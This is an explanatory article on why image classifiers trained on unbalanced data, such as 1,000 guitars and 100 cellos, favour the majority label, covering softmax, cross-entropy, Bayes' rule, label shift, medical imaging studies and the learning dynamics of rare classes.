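# Why image classifiers trained on unbalanced data call a cello a guitar, and how to find and correct such errors

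## How a classifier learns labels, and the cello-guitar example

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "guitar" or "cello". Instead of writing rules for telling the two apart, developers collect photographs that already have the right label, called the training set. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its output fits those labels. The labels in a training set rarely have equal numbers of examples, and when some have many more than others, researchers call this class imbalance. The label with more examples is the majority class, and the label with fewer is the minority class. Classifiers trained on such data tend to be more likely to give a minority image the majority label than to give a majority image the minority label.

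A classifier trained on 1,000 photographs of guitars and 100 of cellos will probably label a clear picture of a cellist on stage "cello", but it will lean towards "guitar" if the picture is dim and the bow is out of the frame. This example is hypothetical, and its figures don't come from any known experiment.

### Two instruments, ten to one

A cello and an acoustic guitar look similar. Both have a hollow wooden body with a waist and a long neck with strings running along it, and many photographs show someone sitting and holding one. They differ mostly in smaller parts and in the player's posture. A cello has four strings, usually played with a bow, while a guitar typically has six, plucked or strummed, and a fretted fingerboard. The cello has two f-shaped holes in its front, where most acoustic guitars have a single round one. A cello stands upright between the player's knees on a spike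 called the endpin, with its neck rising past the left shoulder, while a guitar lies across the lap.

A photograph can easily leave out these clues. Cropping the bottom removes the endpin, the cellist may have put the bow down, and an arm or a music stand may cover the f-holes. The photograph then shows only a waisted brown body with a neck and strings, which could belong to either instrument.

A ratio close to ten to one also occurs in real data. Google's *A large-scale dataset of manually annotated audio events* describes AudioSet, a collection of 2,084,320 ten-second clips from YouTube videos, with labels that people checked. Google's *Guitar* page lists 51,597 clips with that label and its *Cello* page lists 5,282, or about 9.8 guitar clips for every cello clip.

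These are video clips labelled by sound, though, and a clip with a guitar on the soundtrack may not show one. The clips aren't a random sample either, because Google used YouTube metadata and content-based search to pick segments for the annotators. The guitar label also includes electric guitars, which look much less like cellos. Google's *Acoustic guitar* page has only 14,568 clips, fewer than three for every cello clip, although some clips of acoustic guitars may have only the broader label. So the counts suggest that guitars are several times as common as cellos, but they are too rough to give a more exact ratio for photographs.

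In *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, Yuan (2026) defines the imbalance ratio as the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, and writes that it often ranges from 10 to more than 1,000 in real datasets. The guitar and cello set has a ratio of 10, so it is a mild case.

### From pixels to a label

Suppose the trained classifier receives a photograph of a cellist. A computer stores the photograph as a grid of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a colour image as an array with a height, a width and three colour channels. In an ordinary 8-bit image, each entry is between 0 and 255. A picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 of these numbers, and any one of them alone is little help in recognising a cello.

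The first stage of the network turns the pixels into features, a shorter list of numbers that depend on patterns in the image. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, compute these features with small filters. A filter in the first layer might cover a patch of three by three pixels in all three colours, so it has 27 weights. The network multiplies each value in the patch by its weight, adds up the products, and repeats this with the same weights at every position in the image. Training sets the weights, and Birchfield notes that first-layer filters often end up detecting edges and blobs. Later layers apply more filters to the output of earlier ones, so their numbers can depend on larger patterns, perhaps the curve of an instrument's waist or a bow crossing the strings.

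Using the same filter everywhere helps a network recognise shapes in positions it didn't see in training. Birchfield trained two small networks to tell plus signs from circles near the centre of an image, then tested them on shapes in the corners. The convolutional network, which also discarded position before its final step, labelled every test image correctly. The other network, which had no shared filters, labelled 73.3% correctly.

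*Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treats everything before the last layer as a feature extractor and the last layer as a linear classifier. The last layer has one set of weights per class. For "cello", it multiplies each feature by the corresponding cello weight, adds the products, and then adds a constant, the bias, which is the same for every image. The result is the cello logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. The guitar logit comes from the same features and a different set of weights.

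Say the photograph gets a logit of 3.2 for cello and 1.0 for guitar. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum:

P(cello) = e^3.2 / (e^3.2 + e^1.0) ≈ 24.5 / (24.5 + 2.7) ≈ 0.90

Guitar gets the remaining 0.10. The classifier returns the label with the highest probability, in this case "cello".

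Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the label with the largest logit always gets the highest probability. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that only the gaps between logits matter, so adding 5 to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gap is the logarithm of the odds. Here it is 2.2, so the odds are e^2.2, or about nine to one in favour of cello. Softmax works the same way with more labels. In the textbook's example, logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 for cat, chicken and dog become probabilities of 21%, 69% and 10%.

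If a second photograph of the same cellist leaves out the bow and the endpin, the two logits might be reversed, with 0.10 for cello and 0.90 for guitar. The classifier would then return "guitar".

### Counting right answers

The simplest measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. When classes are unequal in size, high accuracy can hide frequent errors on the smaller class. Suppose developers test the classifier on photographs not used in training, again with 1,000 guitars and 100 cellos, and it labels 980 of the guitars and 60 of the cellos correctly. Its accuracy is 1,040 out of 1,100, or 94.5%, even though it labels 40% of the cellos as guitars.

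Recall shows this because it is calculated separately for each class. The recall for cello is the share of true cellos that the classifier labels "cello", which is 60%, against 98% for guitar. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls, here 79%. The function *balanced_accuracy_score* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, computes it. A program that returned "guitar" for every photograph would reach 90.9% accuracy on the same test set, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

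Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls balanced accuracy macro recall and interprets it as the chance that the classifier correctly labels an image drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. Opitz also proves that balanced accuracy, unlike accuracy, stays the same when only the class frequencies change. If the test set had 1,000 cellos instead of 100 and both recalls stayed the same, balanced accuracy would still be 79%, but accuracy would drop from 94.5% to 79%.

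A small experiment in Birchfield resembles the cello case, but with real photographs. The training set had 400 images each of cats, dogs and automobiles but only 90 of trucks, and the test set had 150 of each. Overall accuracy was 50.3%, about twice what chance would give. Recall was 89% for automobiles and 9% for trucks. The network labelled 13 of the 150 trucks correctly and 103 as automobiles. Scarcity may not be the only cause, because images that look alike get mixed up even when the classes are the same size. Cats and dogs had equal numbers of training images, and the network still labelled 68 of the 150 cats as dogs. Birchfield leaves the run with 400 trucks as an exercise for the reader, so the published figures don't show how much each cause contributes.

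### How training weighs the two classes

Training uses a loss, a number that varies smoothly with the network's probabilities and is large when they are bad. Accuracy works poorly for this purpose because a very small change to one weight usually changes no labels, so accuracy stays the same and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weight. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label.

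For the first photograph of the cellist, the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, so the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. For the second, it gave the correct label a probability of 0.1, so the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.303, which is about 22 times as large. The loss approaches 0 as the probability of the correct label approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss.

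The next step, called gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Dive into Deep Learning shows that the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the other. On the second photograph, the slope is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for cello and 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 for guitar, so the step pushes the cello logit strongly up and the guitar logit strongly down. On the first photograph, the same two pushes have a size of only 0.1.

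One photograph does not decide the outcome, however, because training lowers the average loss over all 1,100 images. Yuan rewrites that average class by class. Take the average loss within each class, multiply it by that class's share of the images, and add the results:

average loss = (1,000/1,100) × guitar loss + (100/1,100) × cello loss ≈ 0.91 × guitar loss + 0.09 × cello loss

Cross-entropy gives a guitar photograph and a cello photograph the same loss if the correct label has the same probability in each. But the training set has ten times as many guitar photographs, so the guitar class has ten times as much weight in the total loss.

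If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every guitar and 0.1 on every cello, its average loss is 0.31. A network with these two probabilities swapped has an average loss of 2.10. On a training set with equal numbers of the two instruments, both networks would have an average loss of 1.20. In practice, software estimates the average loss from small random batches of images. These have the same proportions on average, so a batch of 128 would contain about 116 guitars and 12 cellos.

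The shares 0.91 and 0.09 are the priors of the two classes. A prior is a class's share of the images in a collection, before anyone looks at a particular image. The prior depends on the collection. For example, a symphony orchestra's photo archive could easily hold more cellos than guitars.

The posterior is the probability of a class given the image, and Dive into Deep Learning interprets the softmax output as the network's estimate of it. If a sharp photograph of a cellist shows the bow, endpin and f-holes, the posterior for cello is close to 1, even though the prior is only 0.09. If a photograph is so dim and cropped that it could show either instrument, the posterior stays close to the prior, so the majority label is the best guess.

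## Why answering "guitar" minimises the training loss

Many photographs are only partly clear and contain weak evidence for a cello. Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability theory, gives the exact way to combine that evidence with the fact that guitars are ten times as common as cellos.

### Evidence against a ten-to-one prior

Suppose 40 of the 100 cello photographs, and 80 of the 1,000 guitar photographs, show only a brown waisted body held more or less upright. This view is five times as common among cellos (40%) as among guitars (8%), so it is evidence for a cello. But 80 of the 120 photographs with this view show guitars, so anyone labelling one of them from this view alone does best to answer "guitar", which is right two times out of three.

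Bayes' rule puts the same calculation in general form:

P(cello | image) / P(guitar | image) = [P(image | cello) / P(image | guitar)] × [P(cello) / P(guitar)]

The left side is the posterior odds. The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often such an image occurs among cellos than among guitars. The last factor is the prior odds, here 1/10. For the upright brown body, the posterior odds are 5 × 1/10 = 1/2, or one cello for every two guitars.

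"Cello" is the better guess only when the posterior odds are above 1, which requires a likelihood ratio above 10. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026) state in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* that, for any pair of classes, the likelihood ratio in favour of the minority class must reach the imbalance ratio. Some clues far exceed this threshold. If a bow is visible in 70 of the cello photographs and 2 of the guitar photographs, its likelihood ratio is 350, and the posterior odds are 35 to 1 for cello.

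The rule is simplest in logarithms, because multiplying odds then becomes adding. The cello logit minus the guitar logit is the logarithm of the odds in favour of cello, so a prior of ten to one in favour of guitar lowers this gap by ln 10, or about 2.30, for every image. The first photograph of the cellist had a gap of 2.2 and a cello probability of 0.90. If those figures came from a network trained on equal numbers of both instruments, the same evidence with the ten-to-one prior would give a gap of −0.1 and a cello probability of 0.47, and the label would change to "guitar".

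The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how many guitars the collection holds, which *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) describes as a classical result. With two labels, the prior therefore shifts every image's score by the same amount, and the order of the images from most to least cello-like stays the same. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, notes that classifiers with several classes are sensitive to the training priors in a way that two-class classifiers are not. If the labels also included "violin", for instance, the evidence for "cello" against everything else would depend on the mix of guitars and violins.

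### The minimum of cross-entropy

Gradient descent lowers the cross-entropy loss without applying Bayes' rule. The true posterior minimises that loss, so training moves the network towards the same best guess that Bayes' rule describes.

Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, gives a short proof. Take all images that look alike to the network, let p be the share of them that are cellos, and let q be the probability that the network gives to "cello". The average loss over these images is

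−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of the average loss with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p. The second derivative is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum. For the 120 upright brown bodies, p is 1/3. The average loss on them is 0.637 if the network gives "cello" a probability of 1/3, 0.693 if it gives 1/2, and 0.838 if it gives 0.1. Too much confidence in "guitar" therefore raises the loss, as does too little.

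Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) review such scores in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, with cross-entropy as a main example. The true posterior includes the prior, so the network learns the class frequencies of the training set too. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021) note in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* that real networks' probabilities are often inaccurate, so they match the true posterior only approximately.

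More data of the same kind won't remove the tilt. With a thousand times as many photographs, the group of 120 would grow to 120,000, of which 40,000 would be cellos, and the best value of q would still be 1/3. The larger set would pin that value down more precisely. Only a different ratio of cellos to guitars, or images and features that separate the two better, would change it. (On a small training set a large network can also lower its loss by memorising single photographs, which is one of the limits of learning from few examples.)

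The last step, converting probabilities to a label, makes the effect much stronger. A cello probability of 1/3 is accurate, but the classifier returns the most probable label, so it answers "guitar" for all 120 photographs and gets all 40 cellos wrong. Answering "cello" at random a third of the time would raise the error rate on this group from 33% to 44%, though it might look fairer. Ferrer and Ramos note that if all mistakes are equally serious, choosing the most probable class minimises the expected number of mistakes.

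### Two overlapping curves

Real images have thousands of features, but one is enough to show how large the effect can be. Suppose a number x measures how cello-like a photograph is. For each instrument, x is normally distributed with variance 1. Its mean is 0 for guitars and d for cellos, so d measures how far apart the two instruments are.

The heights of the two curves at x are proportional to e^(−x²/2) for guitars and e^(−(x−d)²/2) for cellos. Dividing the second by the first gives a likelihood ratio of e^(dx − d²/2). Setting this equal to 10 and taking logarithms gives the best cut-off:

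x = d/2 + ln(10)/d

With equal numbers of the two instruments, the second term disappears and the cut-off lies halfway between the two means.

If d is 2, the halfway point is 1, and a cut-off there labels 84% of the cellos and 84% of the guitars correctly. With ten guitars for every cello, the best cut-off rises to 2.15, which is beyond the average cello. A photograph with x = 1.6, between the two cut-offs, is 3.3 times as typical of a cello as of a guitar, but the ten-to-one prior reduces its cello probability to 25%, so it is labelled "guitar". Moving the cut-off from 1 to 2.15 lowers cello recall from 84% to 44% and raises guitar recall to 98%.

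On 1,000 guitars and 100 cellos, the shifted cut-off mislabels about 56 cellos and 16 guitars, so its accuracy is 93.5%. The halfway cut-off mislabels about 16% of each instrument, or 16 cellos and 159 guitars, so its accuracy is 84%. Always answering "guitar" is more accurate than the halfway cut-off, at 91%, even though it ignores the photograph.

In *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, Xia and Klusowski (2026) derive the share of the rare class that the best cut-off misses in this model. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the data distribution, since even a classifier built from the exact curves will miss many rare cases when the imbalance is large. With d still at 2, for example, a ratio of 100 to 1 would lower cello recall to about 10%.

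How much damage a given ratio does depends heavily on d:

| Distance d | Recall of both, equal numbers | Best cut-off at 10 to 1 | Cello recall | Guitar recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 2.80 | 4% | 99.7% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 84% | 2.15 | 44% | 98.4% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 98% | 2.58 | 92% | 99.5% | 98.8% |

At d = 4 the curves barely overlap, and the imbalance lowers cello recall by about 5 points. At d = 1 it lowers recall by about 65 points, and the best classifier is almost the same as always answering "guitar", making 99 mistakes on the 1,100 photographs instead of 100. Cello recall passes 50% at a distance of about 2.15, where d²/2 = ln 10. The imbalance ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to how many cellos a classifier will miss, because the effect of a ten-to-one ratio depends on how alike the instruments look.

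Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué give matching formulas for both classes, which imply that the best classifier's total error falls as the imbalance grows, although they write that it rises. At d = 2, with enough data to ignore estimation noise, the total error is 15.9% for equal classes and 6.5% at ten to one. It must eventually fall because always answering with the majority class is wrong only as often as the minority class appears. The error on the minority class does grow, so the overall error can fall even as a larger share of cellos is misclassified.

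### When the image contains no evidence

A photograph so blurred that it could equally well show either instrument has a likelihood ratio of 1. The probability that it shows a cello is then the prior, about 9%, so the classifier answers "guitar" and gets every cello this blurred wrong.

A network that gives this 9% for every image, blurred or sharp, has an average loss of 0.305. Ferrer and Ramos show that no system without access to the images can do better. The network is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. It gives every image a 9% chance of being a cello, and 9% of the images are cellos. Ferrer and Ramos use this case to show that a calibrated system can still be useless.

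The high accuracy of a constant answer is often called the accuracy paradox. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* reports a network for grading gliomas, a type of brain tumour, that was right 74.03% of the time, while a constant answer would have been right 79.46% of the time. The network's balanced accuracy was no better than chance. The study attributes this to strong class imbalance and the visual similarity of the grades, the same combination as in the d = 1 row. Because it compared image slices rather than independent patients, the study makes no claim about whether the gap between the network and the constant answer is statistically significant.

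An informal example sometimes used to explain this error, with leopards and a sofa, mixes two causes, unbalanced classes and misleading evidence. In a collection of 99 leopards and one sofa, always answering "leopard" is wrong only 1% of the time, which seems to explain why a network labels a sofa with a leopard-print cover as a big cat. But the same mistake could occur with balanced classes. If there were 1,000 leopards and 1,000 sofas, and five of the sofas were in leopard print, the odds based on the spots alone would still be 200 to 1 in favour of "leopard". The spots favour the wrong answer because leopard print is rare among sofas, and adding plain sofas wouldn't change that. The doubtful cello is a different case because the evidence weakly favours the right answer but the prior outweighs it.

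### When the best guess does harm

Everything so far assumes that the mix of instruments will be the same in use as in training, and that all mistakes are equally serious. If both assumptions hold, no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average, but often at least one of them is false.

The accuracy of the classifier with d = 2 and a cut-off of 2.15 falls to 71% on a collection with equal numbers of cellos and guitars, where a cut-off at the halfway point would give 84%. In an orchestra's archive with ten cellos for every guitar, its accuracy would be 49%, compared with 93.5% for the best cut-off there. The cellos and guitars look the same as before, and only their frequencies have changed. Researchers call this label shift, or prevalence shift when the classes are diseases.

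This happens regularly in medical imaging. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists sample selection and season among the common causes. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examines the consequences for medical image classifiers, including wrong probabilities and decision thresholds that are no longer optimal.

In the thyroid ultrasound study *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, 73.9% of the development cases were benign, but only 52.2% of the test cases were. By Bayes' rule, if malignant nodules looked the same in both groups, a nodule with a 30% chance of malignancy at the development frequencies would have about a 53% chance at the test frequencies, so its most probable label would change from benign to malignant. Adjusting the probabilities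 for the test frequencies reduced the study's calibration error, both overall and for the malignant cases.

The rule no longer holds when one error is worse than the other, even if the class frequencies in training match those in use. If missing a cello were ten times as bad as mislabelling a guitar, that would cancel the effect of guitars being ten times as common, and the best cut-off would return to the halfway point.

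It also matters whose photographs are mislabelled. Suppose the photographs come from musicians, and a website uses the labels to sort their profiles. At d = 2, cellists supply 9% of the photographs but suffer 78% of the errors. A cellist's photograph has a 56% chance of getting the wrong label, and a guitarist's has a 1.6% chance. These errors don't necessarily average out over time, since a cellist who always plays in dim clubs may get the wrong label on every picture. The rule minimises the total number of errors but doesn't limit how many fall on the same people.

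Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show this effect with real images in *RadSight*. They trained a medical image model to answer 18 yes-or-no questions about each patient's chest CT scan, one per disease. In the natural mix of answers, there was one "yes" for every 4.2 "no"s. The model's accuracy was 83.75%, while the published figures imply that always answering "no" would have scored about 81%. The model was right on 96.45% of the negative cases but only 30.38% of the positive ones, and it never answered "yes" for four of the diseases.

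Liu and colleagues then trained the model on equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Its accuracy on positive cases rose to 71.92%, while overall accuracy fell to 71.65%. In a clinic, where a missed disease is usually worse than a false alarm that a doctor can check, many people would prefer the second model despite its lower score. (The experiment used stored scans, so no patient's care depended on it.)

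The AUC from that experiment also suggests that the prior was the main cause. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it measures how well the model ranks cases, regardless of the cut-off. It was 79.69% for the first model and 79.04% for the second. The two models therefore ranked the scans about equally well, but far fewer positive cases scored above the cut-off for "yes" in the first.

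The two-curve model roughly reproduces the measured recalls. An AUC of 79.69% corresponds to a distance d of about 1.17. With 4.2 negative cases for every positive one, the best cut-off for that distance gives a recall of 26% for positive cases and 96% for negative ones, close to the measured 30% and 96%. With equal numbers of each, the best cut-off gives 72% for both. The published figures are averages over diseases that differ in frequency and difficulty, so some of this agreement is probably luck.

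### Whether anything needs correcting

Some statisticians see this as a reason to leave the classifier alone. If its probabilities are accurate for the population where people will use it, a low probability for a doubtful cello is correct. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) write in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that "Outcome imbalance is not a problem in itself".

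The paper's main example is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant from the patient's age, the tumour's size and the number of small growths inside it. The training set had 518 malignant tumours among 2,695 patients, or 4.2 benign tumours for every malignant one. When tumours were classified as malignant only if their estimated probability was above 50%, the model correctly identified about 30% of the malignant tumours and 96% of the benign ones.

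These figures, the imbalance ratio and the AUC (79% to 80%) are all almost the same as for the chest scans, although one model is a large neural network that reads three-dimensional scans and the other is a small logistic regression with three inputs. Bayes' rule predicts this similarity, which would be hard to explain as a quirk of neural networks.

van den Goorbergh and colleagues found two ways to raise recall for malignant tumours to around 70%. One was to train on artificially balanced data. The other was to keep the original model and lower the threshold from 50% to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training set. The two gave similar labels, but the models trained on balanced data greatly overstated the risk of cancer. Measured on the scale of log-odds, the overstatement was between 1.32 and 1.50. The logarithm of 4.2 is 1.44, so balancing the data had done little more than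 delete the true prior from the model.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. Balancing the training data did not consistently improve AUC with any of the three methods tested, and it generally made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The datasets consist mostly of measurements and patient records rather than images.

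This is good evidence that imbalance doesn't automatically call for retraining. It is weaker evidence for leaving the labels alone, which van den Goorbergh and colleagues don't recommend. They want users to set the threshold according to how harmful each kind of mistake is, and for their tumour data a threshold of 50% would rarely be sensible. Xia and Klusowski argue that people who complain that a classifier misses the rare class really want one that does well on a balanced population, even though their data come from an unbalanced one. Both groups accept that "guitar" is the best guess for a doubtful image when guitars outnumber cellos ten to one and both mistakes are equally bad, but they disagree about how often those conditions match what people want.

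The reply also assumes that the network's probabilities are about right, which is easier to defend for a regression with three inputs than for an image network whose training data included 100 cellos. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested the reply on larger models. They chose the best threshold for each model, then compared the models by F1, which combines precision and recall. On a text task, repeating the rare examples during training raised the F1 of BERT, a large language network, from 0.743 to 0.780, so choosing the best threshold was not enough on that task.

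On bone X-rays with a training ratio of five to one, the gains were tiny. With the same method, the image network DenseNet-169 went from 0.750 to 0.755, a smaller change than the usual variation between runs. DINOv2, a newer image network, went from 0.725 to 0.733 at best. For those images, a well-chosen threshold on the uncorrected network gave nearly all of the improvement. But the training set had 3,948 X-rays in its smaller class, about 40 times the number of cellos in the example.

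## What having few cello images does to the network

The prior favours "guitar" as long as guitars are ten times as common as cellos, however many photographs the developers collect. Having only 100 cello photographs causes other problems, which two hypothetical training sets help to separate from those caused by the ratio. A set of 10,000 guitars and 1,000 cellos keeps the same ratio, so any problem that shrinks with it comes from scarcity. If a problem disappears in a set of 100 guitars and 100 cellos, which is balanced but has no more cellos than before, it comes from the ratio.

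### The first update

Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Balanced Softmax*, split each change that training makes to the last layer's weights into a reward and a penalty. Take the cello weight on one feature, and write h for the feature's value in a photograph and p for the cello probability that the network gives that photograph. The change in the weight is proportional to

(sum over cellos of (1 − p) × h) − (sum over all other images of p × h)

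The first sum, the reward, raises the cello weight on features that occur in cello photographs, most strongly where the network gave "cello" a low probability. The second sum, the penalty, lowers the weight on features that occur in guitar photographs.

An untrained network has no basis for preferring either label, so Zhu and colleagues assume that it gives every label the same probability. They also assume that every feature has the same value in every image. The update for a class is then proportional to

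(number of classes × images in the class) − total number of images

For guitar this is 2 × 1,000 − 1,100 = +900, and for cello it is 2 × 100 − 1,100 = −900. The first step therefore raises the guitar weights and lowers the cello weights by the same amount.

With 100 photographs of each instrument, both updates would be zero. With 10,000 guitars and 1,000 cellos, they would be +9,000 and −9,000, the same per photograph as before. So the effect comes from the ratio, and more data with the same ratio wouldn't change it. Longer training does end it, because the reward and the penalty cancel once 100 × (1 − p) equals 1,000 × p. This happens at p = 1/11, the prior for cello. In this simplified network, the lopsided first updates lead only to the tilt toward guitar that the prior produces anyway, and shifting the threshold can correct that.

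Zhu and colleagues call the rewards and penalties the primary cause of the poor results on rare classes. This calculation can't support a claim that strong, because it assumes that every feature has the same value in every image. Nothing then separates a cello from a guitar, and the network can learn only the class frequencies. The calculation also covers only the first step.

Real features differ between images. Suppose one feature is 1 in the 70 cello photographs and 2 guitar photographs that show a bow, and 0 in the rest. At the first step, the reward for the cello weight on this feature is 35 and the penalty is 1, so the weight rises by 34. Another feature, for a waisted wooden body, is 1 in all 1,100 photographs. The reward for its cello weight is 50 and the penalty is 500, so that weight falls by 450. After this step, even a cello with a bow has a lower cello logit than before. But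 the bow weight has risen, and once the cello probabilities have dropped to about 1/11, its reward grows to about 64 per step while its penalty falls almost to zero.

### Recall can fall before it rises

A network can get worse at recognising cellos before it gets better. If it starts by giving both labels a probability of 1/2, its loss is 0.693 on every photograph. If it then learns only how common each label is in the training data, the loss on guitars drops to 0.095, but the loss on cellos rises to 2.398, more than three times its starting value.

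*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) exactly solves the equations of training for linear networks, which are simplified networks whose layers only multiply and add. When the classes are unbalanced, these networks learn early on the best single output to give for every input, which biases their first predictions towards the majority class.

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022), Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi found the same pattern in networks trained on images and named it the minority initial drop. In one experiment, the majority class had 60 times as many training examples as the minority class. During the first pass through the training set, majority-class recall rose to 100% and minority-class recall fell to zero. After about 200 passes, the network still hadn't begun to learn the minority class.

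The analysis treats the two classes as pulling the weights in different directions. Each class has its own gradient, and following it would lower that class's loss fastest. An actual step follows the sum of the two. A small step lowers the loss on cellos only if

1 + C × cos α > 0

where α is the angle between the two gradients and C is the size of the guitar gradient divided by the size of the cello gradient. Early in training, C is roughly the imbalance ratio. With C = 10, the angle has to be below about 96 degrees, so the loss on cellos rises as soon as the two classes disagree even slightly. For guitars the same fraction is 1/10, and the condition holds at any angle.

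As the network learns the guitars, the guitar gradient shrinks and the cello gradient begins to influence training. Francazi and colleagues expect the time needed to learn the minority class to grow in proportion to the imbalance ratio. They also found that the ratio matters less as training continues. Later, the relative size of the gradients matters instead, and this also depends on how hard each class is to learn.

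Longer training therefore ends the drop, but may not fully make up for it. Francazi and colleagues trained a network with a method that makes both classes' gradients the same size at every step. After about 200 passes, this network had surpassed the best result that ordinary training reached in 3,500.

Small batches make the problem worse. With only about 12 cellos in a batch of 128 photographs, the average gradient for cellos is about three times as noisy as the one for guitars. The cello gradient often pointed the wrong way as a result, so equalising the size of the gradients was no longer enough. Batches with equal numbers of cellos and guitars avoided the drop in all the experiments.

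Adding data at the same ratio would leave the mix of classes in each batch unchanged, so the drop would still occur. It would last for fewer passes through the data, though, because each pass would contain more steps. Shifting the threshold helps little during the drop, because a network that has learned only the prior gives every photograph nearly the same score. The drop matters most to developers who stop training early or compare settings after short runs.

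### Training images and new images

Zhu and colleagues also studied the effect that remains at the end of training. They used ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed dataset with 1,000 classes and between 5 and 1,280 training images per class. Classes with more than 100 images form the head, those with 20 to 100 the medium group, and those with fewer than 20 the tail. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, for 200 passes over the data with ordinary cross-entropy loss, and tested it on 50 new images per class. Average recall was 66.0% for the head, 38.1% for the medium group and 8.8% for the tail.

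For the tail classes, recall on the new images was only about half of recall on the training images. Training recall for these classes was therefore roughly 17%, so the network mislabelled most of the rare images even after training on them 200 times. It underfitted these classes, and what it did learn about them transferred poorly to new images. Recall fell proportionally much less for the head classes.

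Zhu and colleagues combine both failures into one score for each group. The score is 100 minus the training recall, plus the percentage by which recall falls from training to test images. Their imbalance measure is the highest group score minus the lowest. Suppose the classifier with test recalls of 98% for guitar and 60% for cello had training recalls of 99% and 90%. The guitar score would be 1 + 1 = 2, the cello score 10 + 33 = 43, and the imbalance measure 41. The measure adds percentage points to a relative percentage, so it is more useful for comparing networks than on its own. Ordinary training scored worse than training with either of two losses adjusted for class size on every long-tailed dataset they compared, though with only one run on each.

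A network doesn't always underfit the rare class, even at a high ratio. In one version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the most common class has 5,000 training images and the rarest, trucks, has 50. A 32-layer ResNet learned these images almost perfectly but recognised only 62% of new trucks, compared with 94% when it had 5,000 trucks to train on. The cello classifier would probably be closer to this case, because it has only two labels and 1,100 photographs, which a large network can easily memorise.

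If the network memorises the 100 cellos, it removes the training error without learning about cellos that look different. Suppose 1% of all cellos are electric ones with a skeletal frame. A random sample of 100 cellos has a 37% chance of containing none of them, while a sample of 1,000 almost certainly contains some. This problem comes from having few cellos, so it would be just as large if there were also only 100 guitars. Adding varied photographs of cellos reduces it. Longer training doesn't, and may make the network rely more on accidental details of the 100 photographs. A lower threshold for "cello" would catch some of the missed cellos, but it would also label more guitars "cello", and it can't add evidence that the network never learned to use.

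Another measurement by Zhu and colleagues separates this effect from that of the prior. If a network fully minimised cross-entropy, the average probability it gave each class over the training images would equal that class's share of those images. Otherwise, a small change to the class's bias would lower the loss. Networks trained in the ordinary way gave the tail classes less probability than their share, so they favoured the common classes even more than the prior justifies.

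With an imbalance ratio of 10, the shortfall for tail classes was 5% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The smallest class had 500 images in CIFAR-10 and 50 in CIFAR-100. Since the ratio was the same, the scarcity of images is a likely reason for the difference, although the number of classes changed too. ImageNet-LT has even smaller tail classes, but its shortfall was only 13%, so the image count can't be the whole explanation.

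Results on new images vary just as much. In iNaturalist 2018, which has photographs of 8,142 species, the tail classes also have fewer than 20 training images each, but ResNet-50 reached an average recall of 60% on them. The collection has nearly four times as many images as ImageNet-LT, and features learned from common species may carry over to rare ones. If so, 100 cello photographs could help much more in a network already trained on many other stringed instruments.

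Accuracy also depends on how hard a class is to recognise. Shinde, Shrey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Costs*, noticed that a network trained on CIFAR-10 was less accurate on dogs and cats than on aeroplanes, sometimes even when the classes had similar numbers of training images. Most aeroplanes have much the same shape, while dogs vary a great deal. Low recall for cellos could therefore be partly due to how much cellos vary.

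### Fewer features for the rare class

Scarcity also affects the layers that compute the features. In the ResNet trained on unbalanced CIFAR-10, the labels of rare classes depended on fewer, stronger features. The largest contribution of a single feature to the correct logit averaged 8.3 for the four rarest classes and 2.6 for the six most common. In each of the two rarest classes, at least four features were among the most important in more than 90% of the training images, while in the most common class no feature was among the most important in more than 67%.

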